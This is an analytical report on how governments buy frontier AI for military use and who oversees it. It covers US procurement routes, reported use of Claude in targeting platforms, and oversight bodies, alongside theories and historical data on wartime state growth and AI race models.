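# State demand for and oversight of frontier AI in wartime and geopolitical conflict

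## How states buy military AI and who checks its use

State demand for frontier AI is what a government seeks from the companies that build it, whether by buying the technology, financing its development or compelling its supply. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, currently the leading large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Oversight means that someone other than the user checks that a military system is lawful, works and stays within its authorised uses, and has the power to correct it. Many overseers have only part of that power, and some can recommend a change but cannot order one.

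Most of the examples below are American because the United States has the fullest public record. The Trump administration has rebranded the US Department of Defense (DoD) as the Department of War.

### Analysis tools, decision support and autonomous weapons

Armed forces use language models for analysis much as offices do, to search, summarise and draft. Decision-support systems go further by analysing data and recommending options, such as targets, to a person who decides. The best-known American example is Maven, run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, Maven applies machine learning to imagery to identify potential targets for people to assess.

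The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, contrary to a common belief, US policy does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. The meaning of "autonomous weapon" is also disputed, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed definition a critical gap.

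In practice the categories overlap, and a general-purpose model can be part of a targeting system. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses press reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, during the US strikes on Iran in 2026. The platform gathers data from many sources on one screen, and its AI tools help to identify objects, compare courses of action, match weapons to targets and estimate harm to civilians.

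The checks on a military AI system depend on how it is classified. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers only weapons, so software that just recommends targets may never face the senior review required for a drone that selects its own targets. The main safeguard is then the person who reads the recommendation, who may accept it without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

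### Purchase, finance and compulsion

A state can purchase a technology from a supplier, finance its development, or compel a company to supply it through a legal order. DoD made purchase agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Air Force financed development when it worked through the Wright Brothers Institute to support a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. President Trump used compulsion in 2020, when he invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make General Motors produce ventilators.

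A government can also pressure a company by refusing to deal with it. In the US, a supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows officials to exclude that supplier from contracts. A company negotiating with a government knows that it could be compelled or excluded, so a signed contract does not prove that the company was free to refuse.

### One purchase, from stated need to monitoring

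A purchase normally begins when a commander or a planning staff writes down a need. Everyone who checks the system later depends on that statement, because they measure the product against it. A commander can also stop a purchase at this stage by not wanting the product. Officials told GAO that DoD first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the capability as fast as possible. Without clear requirements in the contracts, the officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance measures ahead of follow-on contracts. Suppliers sometimes provide AI without a request, as when a civilian agency bought maintenance-tracking software and received a chatbot with it that nobody had asked for.

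Congress then has to appropriate the money. It can refuse, attach conditions or demand reports. The number of reports DoD owes Congress grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to figures in Fortune (2026), and the department now uses AI to help write them.

Congress has weaker control over how the department organises itself, as the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command shows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for the command, a headquarters for drones and robotic weapons, in September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that such a command needs a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* instead argues that the president may create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, that the Senate must confirm its four-star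 commander, and that only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. Project Agincourt's two leaders wrote in November that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". On either reading, Congress's surest means of control are funding and the confirmation vote.

Once the department has funding, it chooses a legal form for the purchase. An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. An other transaction agreement is a contract form for research, prototypes and follow-on production that is exempt from many of the usual rules on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists limits of $500 million for a prototype project and $100 million for follow-on production, unless DoD leaders find in writing that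 the work is essential to national security and inform Congress. One way to qualify for such an agreement is to give a significant role to a firm that is not a traditional defence contractor, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*. This route suits AI companies new to military work.

Other transaction agreements also weaken the check that losing bidders provide. A company that loses an ordinary contract can protest to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. Both have only limited jurisdiction over other transaction agreements, though some disputes can go to a federal district court. In a 2017 law, Congress directed the secretary of defense to establish a preference for these agreements in science, technology and prototyping programmes. DoD recorded 496 other transaction actions in fiscal 2017 and 4,391 in fiscal 2022.

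Buyers sometimes reject military AI on cost alone. The Army turned down a proposal to license targeting software for its new infantry combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

The terms of use set out what the buyer may do with the model. AI companies publish usage policies that rule out some purposes, but a government may ask instead for an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows. The supplier has the most power while these terms are being negotiated, because it can still refuse to sell. Once the model is in service, leaving is hard for both sides. Anthropic was the first to deploy a model on classified systems, and RUSI's analysts write that separating the company from DoD since the two fell out has involved assets, personnel and knowledge, far more than removing a product. Terms can also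 provide for oversight. DoD's August 2026 rules for AI coding tools, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, require suppliers to guarantee that government data will not train outside models and to let designated officials audit and monitor use.

Before anyone can run the software, an official must grant an authorisation to operate, which accepts the security risk of putting it on a particular network. Classified networks stand apart from the public internet, and only people with clearances can work on them. An official can stop a system here for weeks or months, and the department's leaders have come to treat the wait itself as a danger. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, tells approving officials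 to count delay as an operational risk and to put the reasons for any denial in writing. The release mentions no matching duty to justify an approval, so refusing becomes the more laborious choice. (Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported. If it is the same memorandum, details may have changed.)

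Testing should show whether a system works outside the supplier's demonstration. DoD's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges this independently, but only for programmes on the office's oversight list. In February 2026 the list held 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one fast-track route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. An AI model's reliability can also fall over time as conditions move away from its training data, and a single test before delivery will miss that. A Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a robotics command with its own operational test authority, National Law Review notes. The organisation that wants the weapons would then help to judge them, which would not be independent oversight.

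Lawyers review a weapon before the U.S. Department of Defense acquires or modifies it. Under the department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), they must check that it is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The counter-drone memorandum generally gives them 10 days once they have the necessary information. This review differs from legal advice on a strike, which a military lawyer gives a commander anew for each target.

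Most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. After that, proper use depends largely on the commander, who must use the system in keeping with its design, testing and approval. Monitoring is the easiest step to neglect. GAO questioned officials on 10 of DoD's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten officials are too few to represent all 300 projects, but they were among the people building the systems.

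### The overseers and what secrecy hides from them

| Overseer | What it can stop or correct | What secrecy hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Can decline, restrict or switch off a system | The supplier's training data and methods |
| Military lawyer | Can object to a weapon before purchase or to a strike before launch | How the software arrived at a recommendation |
| Test office | Can reject a test plan and report failures, for programmes on its list | The inner workings of a supplier's model |
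| Inspector general | Can audit and investigate from inside the department | Sensitive operations and intelligence, where the secretary can halt an inquiry |
| Legislature | Can withhold money, refuse to confirm a commander or change the law | Classified detail, which reaches few members and staff |
| Audit office | Can examine programmes and recommend changes, but cannot order them | Some intelligence work; it must also keep classified findings out of public reports |
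| Court | Can block or overturn a decision when someone entitled to sue does so | Evidence that the government withholds as a state secret |
| Supplier | Can refuse terms or stop selling | What users ask the model on classified networks, and what follows |
| Press | Can expose a practice and prompt others to act | Whatever nobody leaks or releases |

Overseers with more access to military AI tend to be less independent. Commanders, lawyers and test offices see the most, but they all work for the department that wants the system. Courts and reporters, who are independent of the department, see the least. GAO comes closest to having both access and independence, since its auditors chose the military cases for their 2026 study from a classified list of over 200 DoD activities.

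Governments can also withhold information that isn't classified. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, and in the new text it anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. The document is unclassified, but the department did not publish it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters obtained the text and revealed the change in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

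### War, undeclared hostilities and rivalry

In open war, a state fights at full scale and publicly acknowledges the war, as Ukraine has done under martial law since Russia's invasion in 2022. In undeclared hostilities, a state fights without formally declaring war, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam and has done in its 2026 campaign against Iran. In peacetime rivalry, states arm against each other without fighting, as the United States and China do now.

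The law of war applies to fighting whether or not anyone has declared war, but the conditions for using domestic emergency powers vary. An emergency power is legal authority that a government may use only in a declared or defined emergency or for national defence. Some of these powers require a declared war, some a proclaimed emergency, and some only a defence purpose. Governments can use the last kind in peacetime, which can give them considerable power over suppliers.

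Demand also has different causes in war and in rivalry. A government at war buys to replace losses and to meet needs its troops report that week, while a government in a rivalry buys against a forecast of what the other side may have in five or ten years, so no armistice ends its demand. The United States has lately been both at war with Iran and in a rivalry with China, so a rise in its AI spending does not by itself show which was the reason.

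### Two questions, and the evidence for each

The claim that state demand for frontier AI rises in conflict and stays up afterwards is a form of the ratchet effect, in which state spending or power grows in a crisis and later falls back only part of the way. Long-run statistics can test for a ratchet across many wars, though none of those wars involved frontier AI. Case histories show how particular governments expanded and dismantled their war economies, but the cases are few and hand-picked. Budgets and contracts are the most direct evidence of demand for frontier AI, but they are easy to misread. For example, a $200 million ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and actual spending can be far lower.

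The larger problem in attributing demand to war is that AI use was already growing. US federal agencies, including veterans' services, more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, before the US campaign in Iran. Military demand would probably have risen in these years without any war, so evidence of a wartime effect has to show a rise beyond that.

The other question is whether oversight weakens, holds or grows, and each kind of evidence on it has limits. Written rules show what officials must do, but the evidence from them can be mixed. The targeting doctrine that allows for the possibility of AI-initiated action, for example, also has new content on reducing civilian harm. Audits examine actual practice, but they use small samples and appear months later. Experiments can isolate automation bias, but their subjects are not in combat. Reports from current wars describe the real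 setting but are hard to verify, and RUSI's analysts judge that the degree of human oversight over AI-enabled targeting in Iran remains unclear. Emergency statutes show how far a government could go, and a court ruling settles one dispute on its facts.

Theoretical arguments support different answers, but none requires demand and oversight to move in opposite directions. A legislature that pays for more AI may also pay for more inspectors. Whether demand falls again after a war will take longest to answer, because no war fought with frontier models has been over long enough to tell.

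## Theories of why war raises state demand and changes oversight

Theories of why wars enlarge states predate language models, so most of them concern taxes, armies and courts. The mechanisms they describe could also affect how governments buy AI. The theories differ on what happens after a war ends.

### Why spending stays up after a war

Tilly (1985) argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that rulers who fought to hold off competitors built states without planning to. An army cost more than a ruler owned, so he had to borrow from people with capital and tax everyone else. In France, borrowing for war raised the royal debt from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion by 1715. Raising this money took collectors, account keepers, police and courts, which outlasted the war and made it easier to raise money for the next one. In general, Tilly argues, the more an activity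 costs, the more organisation it leaves behind. Prussia ended up with an immense bureaucracy because it tried to match the armies of larger neighbours, while England could tax its plentiful trade with a fairly small one.

Tilly admits that the essay contains almost no evidence and that he based the argument on Western Europe. He also thinks the argument fits badly where a state gets its military organisation from abroad, because the ruler then has less need to bargain with the population. This exception could matter for frontier AI, since most states have no leading AI company and would have to buy from a foreign one.

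The need for money explains why government spending rises in a war, but it doesn't fully explain why spending doesn't fall back afterwards. *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) starts from three premises: governments like to spend more, citizens dislike paying more tax, and governments have to pay some attention to citizens. In settled times, people have a fairly fixed idea of a tolerable tax burden, which holds spending down even when they want better services. A major war upsets that idea, and people accept taxes they would have refused before. By the time peace comes, they are used to paying them, so the government can fund things it had wanted earlier but had not dared to propose. Peacock and Wiseman call this the displacement effect.

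In Peacock and Wiseman's account, spending also stays up because war leaves lasting expenses, such as pensions and debt interest, and because it exposes problems people had overlooked. They call the second reason the inspection effect. For example, bombing forced the British state to take over hospital services that charities had run, and afterwards the public wanted it to keep providing them. The theory predicts that spending will peak in each major war and then settle above its pre-war level. British government spending followed that pattern as it rose from 9% of gross national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955, and the pattern remains when Peacock and Wiseman subtract defence and other war-related costs.

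It is hard to know how much Britain would have spent without the wars. In their chapter *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, Peacock and Wiseman concede that British spending was already growing fast just before the First World War. Had it kept growing at that rate until 1955, government would have taken about the same share of output as it actually did. The wars may therefore have affected the timing of the increase more than its size. *The Displacement Hypothesis and Government Spending in the United Kingdom* identifies four possible displacements in data going back to 1836, but a jump in a series doesn't show what caused it. Even if the theory is right, it concerns the whole budget, so a government with more revenue after a war could keep buying AI or spend the money on health and pensions, as Britain largely did.

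In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs counts a ratchet effect only where government stays larger after a crisis than it would have been had it kept growing at its old rate. Suppose a state's spending stands at 100 and grows by 2% a year. A war raises it to 200, and eight years after the war began it has fallen to 130. Without the war it would have reached about 117, so the ratchet is 13 points, not the full 30-point rise. If spending later falls back to the level it would have reached without the war, there was no ratchet under this definition.

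Higgs focuses more on the government's authority over economic decisions than on its spending. A state can hire more soldiers and buy more steel without gaining any new authority. He argues that governments at war so often command people instead of paying them because voters notice prices. If the government pays the market rate for everything, voters see the cost in their taxes. If it drafts men, controls prices or puts its own orders first, much of the cost falls on people without appearing in any budget. After the war, agencies and court precedents remain, and many people object less the next time because they have learned that they can live with the controls or even profit from them. An order that forced an AI company to supply a model, or to drop a restriction on its use, would likewise keep costs out of the budget.

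In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers three objections from economists to the ratchet theory. They treat crises as outliers around a trend with deeper causes, point to countries and periods that do not fit, and find crises after which spending shows no lasting rise. Higgs replies that they are looking for the effects in the wrong place. He gives the example of Americans who served in the War Department and other wartime agencies in the Second World War, then returned to their law offices and classrooms with contacts and a taste for power. Spending data would not record that change. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because neither flat spending nor a country that doesn't fit now counts against it. The growth that a ratchet produces can also partly reverse. *The Nuclear Ratchet*, which applies the idea to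 American nuclear weapons, has to explain why the stockpile later shrank as well as why it grew, and treats ideology as one of the constraints on government.

### Racing a rival

Tilly, Peacock and Wiseman, and Higgs all begin with a war or another crisis. A peacetime rivalry may have no such crisis, and game theorists explain its pressures differently. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so more caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

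A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

- It can stay behind. It then gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.
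- It can undercut the leader by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins the race, and its expected payoff is just under s − Δ.

The follower has no reason to undercut as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower then gets 0.3 whether it stays behind or undercuts the leader on safety. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the follower gets 0.05 from either option. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, although neither team's technology has changed. A lead of 0.4 would bring it back to 50%.

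The formula gives the safest Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of choices from which neither team gains by changing its choice alone. In one of the less safe equilibria, the follower takes no precautions, and the leader's best reply is a safety level equal to its lead, 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. With two teams, a maximum of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, their formulas give a 75% risk of disaster when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and about 83% when both teams know both. This complicates arms control, which depends on each side learning what the other has. They acknowledge that secrecy can also undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

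The teams in the model could be states, and states at war presumably have more enmity than states that trade. But the model doesn't directly explain budgets, because chance determines capability and nobody can buy more of it. A government might still take the formula as a reason to spend, since a longer lead lets the leader be safer. If its rival spends as much, though, the lead stays the same. The model applies more directly to oversight, because testing and legal review take time and a government that fears losing will be tempted to shorten them. The Pentagon memorandum's instruction to count delay as an operational risk fits this reasoning, though it cannot show that a race was the cause.

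The result depends heavily on the assumptions that a disaster hurts everyone equally, only the winner's safety matters, caution slows a team one for one, and the teams choose once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the risk falls only on the developer who skips precautions. Players may also hold back when they can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, and finds that tied firms both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both equilibria. Faster progress in safety favours holding back but does not remove the racing equilibrium.

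The size of the risk also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Mutual recklessness is the only stable outcome when the maximum disaster risk is below about 52%, and mutual caution is the only stable outcome when it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, both outcomes are stable, so each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

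*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes, more bleakly, that any rival state that pauses alone becomes less secure. It models a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The conclusion follows almost directly from this formula, which has no term for a disaster that harms both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues the opposite, that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments fear the technology as much as they fear each other, which game theory can't settle.

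### Why legislators and judges defer

In the race model, nobody can stop a team from cutting its precautions. Real governments have legislatures and courts that might, but Alexander Hamilton thought that war by its nature strengthened the executive at the legislature's expense. Howell, Jackman and Rogowski argue in *The Wartime President* (2013) that scholars had mostly assumed this effect without explaining it.

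Their explanation begins with the difference between national and local results. A president answers to the whole country, while a member of Congress answers to a state or district. If a bill would close an old weapons plant to pay for a better system built elsewhere, the member whose district has the plant would ordinarily vote against it. When the national result matters more, the lost jobs count for less and the member's view moves closer to the president's. War increases deference only to the extent that it changes this balance. According to Howell and colleagues, the Second World War and the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 greatly increased presidential influence, while the Vietnam and Gulf wars increased it only moderately. Howell and Rogowski, in *During wartime, Congress is more willing to defer to the president*, say that the effect extends to domestic policy.

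On this theory, a rivalry with China could lead Congress to defer to the president on AI without any fighting, if legislators came to see AI mainly as a national contest. A dispute about a data centre in a member's own district would make that member less likely to defer. The theory is weakest on measurement, because the argument is circular if the only sign that a war has made politics more national is that Congress deferred. Researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on the votes. Voting with the president is also different from giving up oversight, since a legislator can vote for a weapons programme and still question its managers.

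Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue that deference to the executive is also the right policy. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they assume that governments must trade security against liberty and that an emergency changes the best balance. They argue that the executive has better information than judges and can act faster. They accept that executives make mistakes, but doubt that judges would correct more errors than they introduced. They also reject the ratchet as a theory of civil liberties. Governments have often restored liberties after an emergency, and Posner and Vermeule see no convincing reason why restrictions should generally become permanent. They therefore expect deference to rise and fall with the threat.

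David Cole, a law professor and civil liberties lawyer, replied that they are much more sceptical of judges than of presidents. He argues that a president gets blamed for an attack but gets little blame for detaining the wrong people, especially foreigners who can't vote. Cole also argues that courts can be useful even when they rule late, because a ruling issued after one emergency limits what officials may do in the next.

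Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, rejects the idea that rules are dispensable in an emergency. Emergency-room staff follow strict protocols because they are rushed and a mistake could kill someone. By the same reasoning, a government needs someone to check its facts even more when it is in a hurry. I think Holmes's argument is stronger where a check is quick and catches common errors, while Posner and Vermeule's is stronger for slow litigation over facts that judges can't easily assess.

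### Secret institutions and opaque models

The case for deference assumes that the executive knows more than its overseers, which may be only partly true with AI. An officer can have all the classified intelligence about a target and still not know why a model recommended it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, which hides it from the public and most of the legislature. The inner box is the model, whose reasoning even its users cannot fully follow.

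Democracies normally oversee secret government activity by giving access to a few people who act on the public's behalf, such as members of intelligence committees, inspectors general and government lawyers. A security clearance lets them see classified information, but it doesn't help them understand how an AI system produced its output. They can read the order for a strike and interview the officer who gave it, but the officer may be unable to explain the AI recommendation behind it. On this account, oversight can weaken in wartime because the government uses more AI in secret, even if the rules stay the same and no one chooses to defer.

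Deeks's critics could answer that overseers can check a model without understanding it. A test office can run it on thousands of past cases and count the errors, much as a regulator can approve a drug before anyone knows how it works. Human judgement is opaque too, and software can at least keep a record of its inputs and recommendations. But overseers need access to the test data and the records, and in wartime the department that wants the system usually controls both. Access depends partly on contracts and law, which legislators can change. Deeks has looked to the American rules on covert action, which require the president to approve an operation and inform Congress, as a model for the riskiest uses of AI.

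### Who has a reason to demand scrutiny

War can also create overseers, because people who have what the state needs can ask for a say in return. Tilly argues that when ordinary people resisted taxes and military service strongly enough, European rulers gave them guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Those concessions then limited how later rulers could fight.

Several groups could make such demands today. Taxpayers want to know where the money went. Soldiers want weapons that work and don't fire on their own side. Opposition politicians, competing companies and rival branches of the armed forces stand to gain by exposing a failed programme. During the Second World War, the Truman Committee, a US Senate inquiry, investigated waste in defence contracts. Peacock and Wiseman's inspection effect could also help, since combat exposes faults that don't appear in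 demonstrations.

The bargain depends on people feeling the burden, and military AI may not burden enough of them. A government can borrow the money, classify the contracts and send software or drones where it once sent conscripts. Higgs's argument about hidden costs applies here too, because people rarely resist a burden they can't see. The suppliers are in a stronger position than the public. A few companies have what the state wants, as bankers did in Tilly's Europe, so they can set conditions. But they may prefer a higher price or protection from lawsuits to outside scrutiny.

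### What would count against each theory

Some of these theories can be made to fit almost any single fact, so it is useful to decide what would count as evidence against them before looking at the record. For example, Higgs expects spending to fall after a war, so a fall is not evidence against his theory. The relevant comparison is between postwar spending and the path the state was on before the war.

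| Theory | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Tilly: war builds the state | A state pays for a long, costly war from its own resources, and its tax and supply offices then shrink to their pre-war size |
| Peacock and Wiseman: displacement | Voters reject wartime taxes soon after peace, and spending returns to its pre-war path |
| Higgs: ratchet | Governments repeal their emergency powers and close the agencies, and the next crisis meets as much resistance as the last |
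| Armstrong and colleagues: race | Enmity rises and leads shrink, yet rivals keep up their precautions without any agreement or outside enforcement |
| Howell and colleagues: legislative deference | Congress defers equally in wars that dominate national politics and in wars that do not, on a measure independent of its votes |
| Posner and Vermeule: deference to the executive | Courts that review emergency measures closely correct many errors at little cost to security, or deference persists long after the threat has gone |
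| Cole and Holmes: checks in emergencies | Reviews repeatedly cause harmful delay and catch few mistakes |
| Deeks: double black box | Overseers with clearances find and correct faults in opaque models as often as in ordinary software |
| Bargaining for scrutiny | A war places heavy, visible burdens on taxpayers and soldiers, and no new scrutiny follows |

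## Statistical studies of spending, legislatures and courts in wartime

To show that a war enlarged a state or weakened its courts, researchers have to estimate what would have happened in peace. They usually base the estimate on earlier trends, or on factories, places and court cases that the war affected less. This works better for an industry than for a whole country, because one war can affect many factories, while a country fights only a few large wars in a century.

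### Public spending before and after the world wars

Britain and the United States both won the two world wars, but their public spending changed in different ways afterwards. The table shows spending as a share of national output. The British figures cover all levels of government and, apart from the wartime peaks, come from Peacock and Wiseman. The American figures cover only the federal government, so the levels aren't comparable between the two countries.

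| War and country | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, Britain | 12% (1913) | About half | 24% (1928) |
| First World War, United States | Under 2% (1916) | Over 20% (1919) | About 3% (1925) |
| Second World War, Britain | 30% (1938) | Over 60% | 39% (1950) |
| Second World War, United States | About 10% (1940) | About 43% (1944) | About 11% (1948) |

British government spending was about twice as large a share of output after the First World War as before it. After the Second World War it settled about nine percentage points above its 1938 level, which rearmament had already raised. American federal spending fell most of the way back after both wars, although in the 1920s it was still well above its very small pre-war share. The larger American rise came later, with federal spending reaching about 20% of output in 1953, during the Korean War. It has not returned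 to its 1948 share since. The Cold War may have done more to keep American spending up than the far larger Second World War did, though pensions and health care account for much of the later total.

Whether government spending appears to ratchet up in wartime can depend on the starting year. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) puts US government consumption and investment at 9% of GDP at the onset of the Second World War, 44% in 1945 and 16% by 1948. This measure excludes pensions, benefits and interest, so it is closer to state demand than total spending is. On these figures, demand settled well above its starting level. But 9% is about the share in 1929, and the US national accounts put it at roughly 15% in 1940, after the New Deal. Measured from 1940, the share had hardly risen by 1948.

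Political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson tested for lasting effects more formally in a 1985 article, using long series of spending and revenue for Britain, the United States, France and Japan. They first modeled how each series normally moves from year to year, then added a term for each war and tested whether the jump faded or stayed. For example, if a war adds 40 points to spending, the effect is temporary if the extra amount shrinks to 20, then 10, and eventually to zero. If it levels off at 15 instead, the war coincided with a permanent shift.

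Rasler and Thompson found lasting shifts in government spending mainly after what they call global wars, in which the leading powers fought over control of the international system. Smaller wars usually had no lasting effect. However, each data series covers only a few global wars, and the method can show when spending shifted but not why. The world wars also happened around the same time as the extension of the vote and the Depression, which gave governments other reasons to spend.

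If that pattern still holds, a limited campaign such as the American one against Iran would not by itself permanently raise total public spending. But AI is such a small part of the budget that spending on it could keep growing even if the total did not.

### Taxes and mass mobilisation

For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected top rates of income and inheritance tax in 20 countries over two centuries. They count a country as mobilised for mass war if it is fighting another state and at least 2% of its population is in the armed forces. Taxes on the rich rose much more in countries that mobilised for the First World War than in those that did not. The top federal income tax rate in the United States went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

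Scheve and Stasavage explain the difference with an argument about fairness. If the state conscripts poor men's labour while the rich stay at home and profit from war orders, voters will want the state to take some of the profit. Comparing countries that fought with neutral ones makes this more convincing than one country's history would, because a worldwide change in ideas about tax should have affected the neutrals too. But countries did not join the war at random, and peacetime governments have also raised these taxes. The US top rate fell to 25% by 1925, then rose to 63% in 1932, during the Depression.

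The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty and would need nearly 7 million in uniform to reach the 2% threshold. Without conscription on that scale, the fairness argument is much weaker.

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson asked whether past wars leave a state better able to tax. In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), they model a government that must decide how much to invest in tax offices and records before it knows whether war will come. If a foreign war is likely, every group in the country expects to benefit from defence, so even those out of power have a reason to support the investment. The risk of civil war has the opposite effect, because each group fears that its opponents will use the revenue against it.

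They then measured the share of years each country had spent in external conflict since 1816, or since independence if that came later. Countries with a higher share tended to have more developed tax systems. This correlation fits the model but could have other causes. Rich and well-organised states are able to fight more often, and states that fought and lost badly may have disappeared and so be missing from the data.

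### How aircraft plants responded to wartime orders

Aircraft manufacturing became the largest industry in the United States during the Second World War. According to Ilzetzki, aircraft purchases peaked at about 10% of pre-war GDP. From January 1942 to the wartime peak, monthly output grew about 3.5-fold while hours worked and factory space each grew about 2.5-fold, so the industry was making over a third more aircraft per hour worked and per unit of factory space.

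Economists had long attributed such gains to learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better with practice. They drew learning curves from the correlation between a plant's experience and its productivity. Ilzetzki shows that much of the causation could run the other way. Officials gave more orders to plants they expected to deliver quickly, so plants that were already productive gained the most experience.

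To get around this, Ilzetzki uses changes in orders that came from military strategy and not from a plant's efficiency. After Pearl Harbor the armed forces wanted more bombers, and later they needed transport aircraft for operations in the Pacific and Italy. He predicts demand at each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, which give 204 combinations of plant and model. He compares changes within each combination, so a line making complex bombers doesn't count as less efficient than one making simple trainers.

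A 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. A productivity measure that also accounts for factory space rose by a similar amount. If the relationship between demand and output per hour held for large changes, doubling a production line's orders would raise its output per hour by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

Productivity gains were larger in plants already short of capacity, which is why Ilzetzki calls the process learning by necessity. Plants with above-median use of their factory space at the start gained about 60% more in output per hour than the others. They had more to save by changing their methods, because adding another shift was already expensive. Before the war, workers built aircraft almost by hand to each buyer's specification, and orders were too irregular to justify production lines. During the war, plants standardised their models,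 moved to line production and sent more work to subcontractors.

Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, a Harvard economist who discussed an early draft of Ilzetzki's paper, notes in Chodorow-Reich (2021), *Discussion*, that very tight labour markets are rare, that physical productivity is hard to measure, and that demand, experience and productivity can all affect each other. Using strategic shifts in demand and counting hours per aircraft deals with much of this. But capacity shortages were not randomly assigned to plants, and the busier plants were also older. Controlling for age slightly widened the gap between the busier plants and the others, so age probably does not explain it. Ilzetzki kept the main conclusion in the version published in 2024.

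The study's estimates become too imprecise after about a year to show whether the gains persisted, although busy plants with large wartime output patented more in the following decade. Hours per aircraft are also a poor guide to safety. In 1943 the Truman Committee confirmed that a Curtiss-Wright subsidiary had delivered defective engines.

### Research contracts and the places that won them

Wartime research orders seem to have had much longer effects. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities for military research from 1940 to 1945. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected all 2,254 of its contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and linked the resulting inventions to American patent records.

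They compare pairs of a technology and a county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where laboratories at MIT and Harvard worked on radar. For each pair, they calculate the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then test whether patenting in later decades grew more in pairs with a higher share, relative to each pair's pre-war record and general trends.

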